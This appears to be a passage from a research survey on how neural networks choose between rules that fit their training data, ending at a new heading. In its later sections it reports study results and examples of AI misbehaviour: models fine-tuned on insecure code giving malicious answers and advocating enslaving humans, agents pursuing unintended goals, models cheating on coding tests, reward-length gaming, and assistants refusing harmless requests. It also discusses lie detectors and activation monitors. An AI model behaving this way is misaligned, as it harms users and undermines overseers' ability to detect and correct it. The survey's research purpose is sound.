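The first-order test checked whether a model had learned which shape went with each noun in training. When Cacioli scored each model against its own training text, it always ranked the right shape word above a wrong one. The second-order test used nouns the model had never seen, and accuracy was between 51% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Changing the size of the model or the amount of text made no difference. The text did contain the pattern, since a Bayesian learner like Kemp and colleagues' inferred an α of 0.005 from it, which represents a very strong belief that each noun has one shape.

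Cacioli concludes that predicting the next word teaches such models individual nouns but not the overhypothesis. The second-order test cannot support that conclusion, because it tested which of two shape words the models matched to a noun without giving them any example of the thing the noun named. Someone who knows that all zulls share a shape, but has never seen a zull, can only guess the shape, so the Bayesian learner would also score 50%. The overhypothesis becomes useful after one example. With α at 0.005 and ten possible shapes, seeing one zull raises the probability that the next one has the same shape from 10% to more than 99%.

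A smaller test did give the model one example, as in the experiments with children. The model read "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing" before Cacioli asked for the shape of a zull. The example improved the right shape word's average rank from 5.65 to 4.28. But the rank was almost the same, 4.33, when Cacioli asked about a different new noun after the same sentence. A learner with the overhypothesis would have become nearly certain about zulls and learned little about other things, so this test is better evidence that the model failed to learn the overhypothesis.

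Even here, the model may have failed because it couldn't tell the new nouns apart. Its internal activations for different new nouns were almost identical (a similarity of 0.999, where 1 means that they point in the same direction). Cacioli traced this to training, which had never adjusted the numbers that represent these nouns when they enter the model. A model with this problem will treat the nouns alike whatever it has learned about shape, whereas a two-year-old can tell "zull" from "dax".

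In another version of the text, one group of nouns had consistent shapes and another had consistent textures. For the texture nouns, the models chose correctly 98% to 100% of the time when the sentence pattern showed which group the noun belonged to, but only 14% to 24% of the time from the noun alone. Cacioli attributes this gap to the models having learned which words fill which slots in a sentence, which the repetitive sentences may have encouraged. Cacioli also allows that the models may have had a general preference for shape words and applied it where it was wrong.

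The study does not settle whether word sequences alone can teach an overhypothesis. The same 32 nouns recurred throughout the text, so a model could store each noun's shape in its weights and never had to learn a noun from the sentence before it. Models that have to use context during training behave differently. Chan and colleagues' small transformer began to follow simple rules in prompts after training on sequences that required such rules. Cacioli also cites models by Lake and Baroni that developed mutual exclusivity after training on many small artificial languages. A fairer experiment would keep introducing new nouns during training, then test the model on a single example of a noun it had not seen.

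### Texture and shape in image classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that image classifiers tend to identify objects by texture, while people identify them by shape. Their test images combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. The *shape bias score* is the proportion of answers that match the shape, out of all that match either the shape or the texture. Lu, Thorat and colleagues report in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) that adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90, while neural networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4.

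This "shape bias" differs somewhat from the one psychologists measure with made-up words such as "dax". The classifier has to recognise an unusual picture of a category it already knows, whereas the child has to decide what a new word covers, so a learner could have one preference without the other.

Some image classifiers rely more on texture than shape in photographs, but networks trained on other images can favour shape. In a more controlled experiment, reported in *What shapes feature representations?*, Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen trained two kinds of network on artificial pictures in ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures. When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, the networks represented colour much more clearly than shape. When shape and texture predicted it equally well, they represented shape more clearly. In both cases, the favoured feature was the one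 that a linear probe could read more easily before training. The other feature sometimes became harder to read than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label.

Lu and colleagues tried to change the preference by imitating how human sight develops. Newborns see a blurred world with little colour and can't detect faint contrasts. The researchers used measurements of these abilities from birth to age 25 to degrade the training images, starting with a newborn's vision and gradually improving it. The tests used clear images.

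To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, they split each image into patterns of light and dark stripes, from broad to fine, and deleted the patterns that were too faint. At age *t* in months, a pattern disappears if its power is below

threshold = *P* × β × (1 − *C*) ÷ max(*t*/λ, 1).

*P* is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, and *C* is human contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose β, which sets the threshold at birth, and λ, which controls how quickly it falls. Suppose β is 0.0001 and λ is 100. If *C* is 0 at birth, a newborn's version of the image loses every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. If *C* has reached 0.9 by 200 months, the threshold is a twentieth of its value at birth.

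The researchers then trained the same network with different parts of this treatment.

| What developed during training | Shape bias score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clear images throughout) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

The development of contrast sensitivity alone produced a strong shape bias. Blurring, which earlier work had emphasised, had a much smaller effect. The researchers think this is because strong patterns carry an object's overall form, while many of the faint ones carry only texture. The table reports one trained network per condition, but the full treatment also raised the score on three sets of photographs and in eight other architectures.

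On the largest set of photographs, a version with a shape bias score of 0.83 was about four percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, but a milder version with a score of 0.70 was slightly more accurate. The change helped on a different test, in which the network had to find abstract shapes hidden in scenes. The version with the strongest shape bias found 36% of them, compared with 9% for the ordinary network. A network trained on pictures with altered textures, a common way to raise the shape bias score, found 14%.

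Lu and colleagues note that the network's shape bias was already strong at a simulated age of about 20 months, close to when children acquire theirs. I don't think we can learn much from the similar timing, because the researchers chose how many months each pass through the photographs represented, and used one, two or four in different versions. The network also learned from labelled photographs throughout, which babies don't do.

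### What makes a feature simple

Researchers often explain results like these with *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules when more complicated ones fit equally well. One proposed reason is that many more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to find a simple one. Another comes from mathematical analysis of simplified networks, which first learn the features that account for most of the variation in the data.

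This tendency can outweigh accuracy. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on lists of ones and zeros, using an easy feature and a hard one that each partly predicted the label. The easy feature needed only a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one needed an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. The network had just 256 examples to learn from, and more might have helped it learn the hard feature.

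Whether a rule is simple depends on what the network already represents. Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and says "yes" when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero. To compute an exclusive or, it must say "yes" when only one input is 1, which requires

*w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0.

It must also say "no" when both inputs are 0 and when both are 1, which requires

*b* < 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0.

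Adding the first pair gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, and adding the second gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* < 0. They can't both be true, so no choice of weights works. But if earlier training has given the network a third number that is 1 exactly when the two inputs differ, it can use that number as its answer, and the rule is then as simple as any other.

This helps explain how pretraining can change a default. For an untrained network, whether "the" comes before "a" is a much simpler pattern than the form of the main verb. After training on billions of words, the network may be able to use the verb's form just as easily. The rule that sounds simpler is also not always the easier one for a model to learn. Most of Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues' models generalized by grammar rather than length, even without counterexamples, although a rule about the number of words in a sentence sounds simpler than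 one about irregular past-tense verbs.

Some models could detect the grammatical features but still relied on surface ones, perhaps because the surface ones were easier to extract. However, the 2020 study didn't measure which features were easier to extract at each stage of pretraining. In the infant-vision experiment, removing faint texture early in training probably made shape the easier feature to learn, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this directly either.

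Without such measurements, explaining a model's choice by simplicity bias can be circular, since anyone can call the chosen feature the simple one afterwards. The experiment with colours, shapes and textures avoids this because the probes ranked the features before training began.

### Architecture, order and chance

Models trained on the same data can still differ. Mueller and Linzen trained models with different numbers of layers on the same speech to children. Models with two layers in each half put the right verb first in 49% of the questions, and those with eight did so in 73%. Sixteen layers did no better (70%). Among models trained on web text, adding layers also helped much more than widening the existing ones. This may be because each layer can combine the phrases that earlier layers have found, much as grammar builds clauses out of phrases.

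Much smaller changes can affect what a network learns well. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models with different *activation functions*, the fixed curves that a network applies to its intermediate numbers. Curves tuned for mathematics, with only 128 adjustable numbers, made models worse at natural language and code. The study measured how well the models predicted text and answered questions, so it doesn't show whether the curves would change which rule a model picks when two fit the examples.

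The training objective also affects which rule a model learns. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compared objectives on five ambiguous grammar tasks. Next-word prediction was the only one that consistently led transformers to the grammatical rule, though they still averaged about 75% accuracy on two of the tasks. Models trained only to produce the transformed sentence, or to fill in gaps, often failed to learn it.

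The evidence on training order differs between text and images. With text, thirteen of the 31 teams in the first BabyLM challenge tried putting easier material first, and most saw no consistent improvement. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) likewise found no special benefit in presenting children's language in its natural order, though the source and make-up of the text mattered. These studies mostly measured general ability, so order could still affect a model's defaults. Mueller and Linzen suggested training on speech to children until a preference for grammar appears, then moving on to other text.

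For images, order did make a difference. Lu and colleagues trained one network on simulated ages in sequence and another on the same mixture in random order. After the early part of training, the random-order network had a markedly weaker shape bias. The network trained in sequence kept its preference for shape even though it ended its training on nearly clear images, which normally encourage a preference for texture.

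Chance makes all these comparisons harder to interpret. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained 80 copies of each model on ambiguous questions like the ones about newts, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. The copies' scores fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, so copies trained on the same examples could learn different rules. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each of their models only once, so the drop from 46% to 27% when they gave a model ten times as much Wikipedia text may be partly luck.

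## Unwanted defaults in trained assistants and what they mean for safety

Copies of a network can learn different rules from the same examples and do equally well in training, so a developer can't tell from good results which rule a model has learned. An experiment with the video game CoinRun became a standard illustration of why this matters for safety. The player starts at the left end of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents (programs that choose the player's moves) with a reward only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but usually ran past the coin to the end of the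 level.

Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. They consider this potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do far more damage than one that gets stuck.

The agent did pick up some coins, but mostly because they were in its way. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a similar agent with a program that only moved or jumped right. The program got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the trained agent did only about 3.6 percentage points better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

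### The safety argument

The same reasoning applies to any trained system, and it has four premises.

1. The training data fit both the behaviour the developer wants and some other behaviour.
2. The model's default determines which of the two it learns.
3. Tests drawn from the same source as the training data can't reveal which one it learned, because both give the right answers there.
4. After release, the model encounters situations in which the two behaviours differ.

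If all four hold, a model can pass every test and then do something its developer never wanted.

The premise about tests is strictly true only if the two behaviours never differ on data from that source. If they differ in a small share ε of cases, the probability that a test of *n* random cases includes at least one conflict item is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 cases has about a 1% chance of including a conflict item. An assistant that handles 10 million requests like those in the test will receive about 100 conflict items. If users' requests differ from the test cases, it may receive many more.

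A few examples that distinguish between the rules can make the first premise false. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins in the rightmost fifth. But developers can add such examples only if they think of moving the coin.

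The second premise needs some qualification, because a default may belong to one trained copy of a model rather than to the training method. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently following colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. In one experiment, 100 agents were trained identically except for the random seed. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many chose the line and others the gem, though most still moved around the maze efficiently.

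The agents that chose the green line were probably following colour rather than shape. A digital image stores yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line by its green component alone, and it will then choose a green line too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found evidence that this explained much, but not all, of the difference between agents. An experimenter who had tested only the green line could have mistaken a colour rule for a shape rule.

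Earlier training can also affect which goal an agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach one object or two objects in succession. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour, unlike those of Langosco and colleagues. They also still favoured features of the first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked them. Assistants are also trained in stages, so their behaviour may depend on earlier stages as well as the latest one. But these agents were small networks in a toy world, so they are weak evidence about language models.

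### Unintended habits in released assistants

*Post-training* is the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets for it, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, argue that these datasets also contain accidental patterns, which models learn to use as cues. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5+8=13. It answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The wording triggered the denial, even though the model could do the sum.

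Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to find such failures without access to a model's weights. A researcher first describes the failure to look for, such as wrongly contradicting the user. SURF has a large stock of short descriptions of prompts, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five of these descriptions. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each description *a* the weight

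*w*(*a*) = sum of the scores of the kept prompts that used *a*.

If two kept prompts score 80 and 90 and both mention vouchers, the description "mentions vouchers" gets a weight of 170. Descriptions with higher weights are more likely to appear in the next round, so the search moves towards combinations that cause the failure.

The researchers looked for five kinds of failure in seven models. The table shows how many of the 75 prompts at the end of each search produced the failure. "Cold analysis" means concentrating on a task while ignoring something more important, such as the user's distress.

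| Model | Refusal of a harmless request | Cold analysis | Wrong contradiction | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 100% | 85% | 47% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 91% | 39% | 15% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 60% | 13% | 4% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 12% | 52% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 63% | 23% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 88% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
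| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 39% | 9% | 32% | 0% |

SURF searches for prompts that make the models fail, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. A score of 100% for refusals means SURF could fill its whole list with harmless requests that the model refused. In one case, Sonnet refused to help with routine code that mentioned invoices and vouchers. In another search, Opus treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

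The failures recurred when Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts and sampled many answers to each, with the models typically failing tens of percent of the time. Adding the long set of standing instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models made failures much rarer, so people who use Claude with those instructions would probably see fewer of them.

A second tool, TURF, traces a failure back to the training data. This requires a model whose training data is public, so the researchers used Tülu 3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 built from Llama 3.1. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every question in the data and ten of every answer. Given a failure, TURF identifies what was wrong with the answer, finds the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the data, and checks the questions that those answers responded to. The likely trigger is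 the feature of the failing prompt that is most common among those questions.

For instance, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a question used elaborate language. TURF found elaborate language in the questions for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses came from one coding dataset.

A match like this is only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data. Tülu 3's data included about 250 examples that corrected false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. These examples fit both a rule to deny false claims and a rule to deny any claim made in this form. Tülu 3 seemed to have learned something close to the second rule, since it also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples, or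 adding questions about real inventors with normal answers, made the models deny fewer true claims, and they still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. This is good evidence that ambiguous examples caused the failure.

Accidental cues can also affect test scores. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became about 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2, hardly changed. A benchmark with only one style of question would have missed this. Some accidental habits appeared in all three sizes of Tülu 3, up to 405 billion weights. Later reinforcement learning weakened some of these habits and strengthened others. The commercial models' training data are not public, so it is only a reasonable guess that their failures have the same cause.

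### Narrow training with broad effects

A default can also determine how widely a model applies what it has learned. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and argued for enslaving humans. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, appeared in roughly 20% of GPT-4o's answers to the test questions and about 50% of those from the later GPT-4.1.

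*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. The educational examples contained much the same code as the examples that produced the effect, but they included an innocent reason for writing it. So the models seem to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would give such answers.

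In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After fine-tuning on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The training examples fit both the narrow rule "give bad advice about cars" and the broad rule "behave like a bad character". A question about money is a conflict item because the two rules lead to different answers.

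To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, then strengthened each one. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment. The strongest responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made such answers less common in the misaligned versions.

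Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, or *personas*, during pretraining. A character who gives bad advice about everything will also give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that persona helps the model fit the training examples. The model then also picks up the character's other habits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such features in four open models. The web pages that activated them most included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on computer-written questions and answers based on the same material did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found broad misalignment after fine-tuning on human-written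 answers to chemistry questions, especially those that readers had voted down. The question-and-answer format may therefore matter more than who wrote the text.

It is less clear whether all these cases involve the same persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training on four unrelated kinds of bad data draws on a shared core that exists in the model before fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt also compared four kinds and found only a partial overlap, strongest between insecure code and bad medical advice.

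Even harmless training data can have unexpectedly broad effects. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asked for a bird species and the assistant gave a name that was common in the 19th century but is no longer used. The model then often behaved as if it were living in that century. It said that the United States had 38 states and called the electrical telegraph a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model to name Israeli dishes whenever someone asked for a dish, and it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features for Israeli food had not. The researchers call such effects *weird generalization*.

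Their explanation has two parts. A modern assistant would be very unlikely to give only outdated bird names, so training favours a model that acts as if it were the 19th century. But a model that did this only when asked about birds would fit the examples equally well. In Bayesian terms, if *D* is the training data,

P(broad | *D*) ÷ P(narrow | *D*) = [P(broad) ÷ P(narrow)] × [P(*D* | broad) ÷ P(*D* | narrow)].

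Both rules predict the data equally well, so the last ratio is 1 and the result depends only on how probable each rule was beforehand. More bird names would not help a learner choose between the rules, just as more red cubes would not help a child work out whether "dax" means a shape or a colour.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the broad rule starts out more probable because the pretraining text has many 19th-century speakers and nobody who sounds Victorian only when asked about birds. The broad rule may therefore be simpler for the model to represent, which would make this a case of simplicity bias. They acknowledge that they worked out this explanation after seeing the results and can't yet predict which narrow datasets will have broad effects.

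### Whether the narrow rule is harder to learn

If the broad rule wins because it is simpler, the narrow one should be harder to learn. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Turner and colleagues that trained models to give malicious medical advice. The models that misbehaved only on medical questions needed larger changes to their weights than the ones that misbehaved generally to fit the examples equally well. Zhang and colleagues cite later work in which the broad solution was also more efficient and more stable.

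Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrow solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They trained one Qwen model on a dataset of risky financial advice, and the conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gives the number of learning-rate schedules as 29. Among runs that fitted the training data equally well, none gave clearly better answers elsewhere. This suggests that a model is unlikely to find a narrow solution by accident, but doesn't show that it can't learn one.

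Drake and Eberstadt found conditions in which a model learned the narrow rule. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the form of the changes. A lower *rank* means a tighter restriction. After training on insecure code, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights gave misaligned answers to 10.4% of general questions at rank 1 but only 1.3% at rank 64. With ordinary fine-tuning, the rate was about 0.3%, although the model had learned to write insecure code. The researchers think a tightly restricted model reuses the bad persona because it has too little capacity to learn the coding habit separately.

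This doesn't make ordinary fine-tuning safe. The same model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that GPT-4o becomes broadly misaligned even when fine-tuned on insecure code, but smaller Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, showed little misalignment from insecure code at any rank. So the data, the training method and the model all seem to affect how much harder the narrow rule is to learn.

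Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how behaviour spreads from the subject of the training data to other subjects. If *p*₁ is the share of unsafe answers on the training subject and *p*₂ is the share on another subject, then across five models

Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(*p*₁).

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes and families fell on roughly the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so changes that reduced misbehaviour on other subjects also reduced the trained behaviour.

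Training only some of the layers changed the slope, β. For models trained on bad medical advice and tested on questions about do-it-yourself jobs, β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If α is −0.5 in both cases, a rise in unsafe medical advice from 50% to 84% corresponds to a rise in unsafe do-it-yourself advice from 31% to about 55% with the steeper slope, but only to about 45% with the shallower one. Training the later layers therefore allowed a narrower solution, in which bad medical advice spread less to do-it-yourself questions.

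By contrast, models trained to be sycophantic about legal questions were about equally sycophantic about other subjects, whichever layers the researchers trained. The models may not have treated the subject as relevant to this behaviour.

### Where a bad default does harm

The consequences of an unwanted default depend on what the model is for. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to detect an assistant's lies, and most of the lies in the training data are also emotional. Because lying was one of the weakest features in the fine-tuning contests, the classifier may learn to detect emotion and miss calm lies. This does no harm by itself, but the developer may trust the assistant more because the classifier flags no lies. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention a similar problem in medicine, where a classifier classified skin lesions as malignant if the photograph included a ruler.

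A monitor can also look at a model's activations instead of its answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It was more active even when just 5% of the training data were bad, although the tests found no misaligned answers at that level. However, the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for.

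A *reward model* scores an assistant's answers during reinforcement learning, usually as a substitute for human ratings. Suppose people preferred accurate answers, but these were also longer, and the reward model learned to reward length. A classifier makes this kind of mistake only when it is given a conflict item. But reinforcement learning would push the assistant to produce conflict items, because long, inaccurate answers would score better than short, accurate ones. The assistant could get steadily worse while its measured reward improved.

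Direct experiments on ambiguous data for reward models are hard to find. In the closest real case, a reward affected more than its developers intended. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI rewarded a model for using metaphors about creatures when a prompt gave it a nerdy persona. The habit spread to other personas, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they didn't belong.

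Zhao and colleagues studied this kind of spread in 120 fine-tuned models, which had learned habits such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests. Each model learned its habit under one of 15 standing instructions. The further that instruction moved the model from its usual state, the more narrowly confined the habit tended to stay, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. These models learned by fine-tuning on examples, so the results don't show that habits learned from rewards would spread in exactly the same way.

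An unwanted default in the assistant's own behaviour affects users directly. It can produce anything from an unnecessary piece of code to dangerous medical advice, and it can be difficult to test for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the bad data or adding harmless training made emergent misalignment disappear from general tests. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad data. Tests that resemble the training data reveal this problem but hide the one in CoinRun, so a developer may need both tests that resemble the training data and tests that differ from it.

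### When the default is right or the data are wrong

Many defaults match what people want. GPT-3 nearly always sorted reviews by sentiment rather than length or punctuation, which is almost certainly what someone who supplies positive and negative reviews wants. Vision-language models mostly share people's bias toward shape.

Broad generalization can also be helpful. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers almost disappeared. Fine-tuning on good health advice worked nearly as well, even though insecure code had caused the misalignment. Mukherjee and colleagues cite work in which training a model to be truthful on one set of topics made it more accurate on others.

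Published failures also make bad defaults look more common than they are, because researchers search for them. Even SURF found few cases of unneeded mathematics in most models, and its final list included only one harmless request that Opus refused. But good performance on everyday tasks is only limited evidence that a model will do well on rare, high-stakes ones, where developers have fewer examples and users have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

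Some failures come from wrong data instead of ambiguous data. Tülu 3 sometimes answered simple questions with fiction, and Murray and colleagues found the same kind of answer in its training data. In one example, a parent asked how to encourage a child to read, and the response was a story about a boy called Alex. The model had learned what the examples showed, and a developer who read them could have seen that they were bad.

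Emergent misalignment involves both bad data and ambiguous data. Insecure code is bad data, and removing the bad examples would have prevented the misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only after the bad share of the data reached a threshold, which ranged from 25% to 75% depending on the subject. The examples are also ambiguous, because they fit both a lesson about code alone and a lesson about everything the model does. With the Israeli dishes and the false claims about inventions, each answer was acceptable by itself, so a developer could have checked every example and found nothing to remove.

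## Changing a model's defaults through training

A developer who knows that a model has learned the wrong rule can often correct it by adding examples where that rule gives the wrong answer, such as English code labelled X. But it is hard to know which examples to add, since some unwanted rules only show in situations that nobody has thought to test. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to control what a model learns from data that remain ambiguous. These methods differ in how much the developer must know beforehand about the unwanted feature.

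### Adding good examples

A developer who suspects that some of the training data are bad, but can't find the bad examples, could mix in a lot of good ones or train on good ones afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested both remedies on emergent misalignment in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient made up 20% of the set, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did 4.3% of the time when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

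The effect was larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers instructed it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with that instruction was still 22.3%. Code-related cues could also bring out misalignment when training on insecure code was followed by training on 10,000 good conversations.

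The good conversations contradict the rule "always behave like a bad character", but they fit the rule "behave like a bad character when the request looks like programming". To eliminate the second rule, a developer would need good answers to requests that look like the bad data, which requires knowing what the bad data look like.

### Naming the unwanted trait

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the instruction after training. Two groups published the idea in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and capitals. When every training example began with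 "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

Adding the instruction to answer in Spanish makes the examples more ambiguous. They still fit the rule "always answer in Spanish", but they now also fit "answer in Spanish when told to". An instruction-tuned model already follows the second rule, so it has little to learn from these examples about when to use Spanish.

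A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model gives the word in the training example a probability *p*, training pushes that word's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the unwanted trait shows in a single word with a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. An instruction that raises the probability to 0.9 reduces the push to 0.1. The instruction doesn't make the capitals more likely, so training still pushes towards them at nearly full strength.

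Tan and colleagues found that the meaning of the instruction was crucial, as this explanation predicts. For models trained on insecure code, "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment. So did a description of a coding assistant whose code often has subtle errors, but a similar description that didn't mention errors did not work. They also taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. Teaching a model that Alice writes in capital letters, then using "You are Alice" as an inoculation against capital letters, was less effective.

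The "malicious, evil assistant" instruction also worked on two other datasets. One contained examples of cheating on tasks. The other contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and training on it had made the model broadly misaligned even though no answer was harmful. All the inoculated models still learned the narrow habit in their data, such as writing insecure code. The instruction therefore produced the narrow solution instead of the broad one, which changes to the learning rate could not do.

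In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a spurious feature. They trained a Llama 3 model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was rated 3 or 4 and every other review was rated lower. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious feature. Vaguer instructions helped less, and instructions that named the wrong cue, such as food, helped much less. A developer who doesn't know about the ambiance cue therefore can't expect the method to help much.

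The same researchers trained an untuned model, Qwen 2, on programming solutions that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. The model presumably still learned from these examples how to follow instructions and write valid code.

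Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. In four cases, the correlation between this strength and the success of the inoculation was between 0.57 and 0.90. But none of the four instructions tested on Qwen 2 got it to cheat before training, and all four still worked better than adding a warning against cheating after training. This result makes the recommendation less useful, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because an instruction may make cheating more probable without making it the model's usual answer. Small changes in wording can also matter. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

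### Where inoculation leaks

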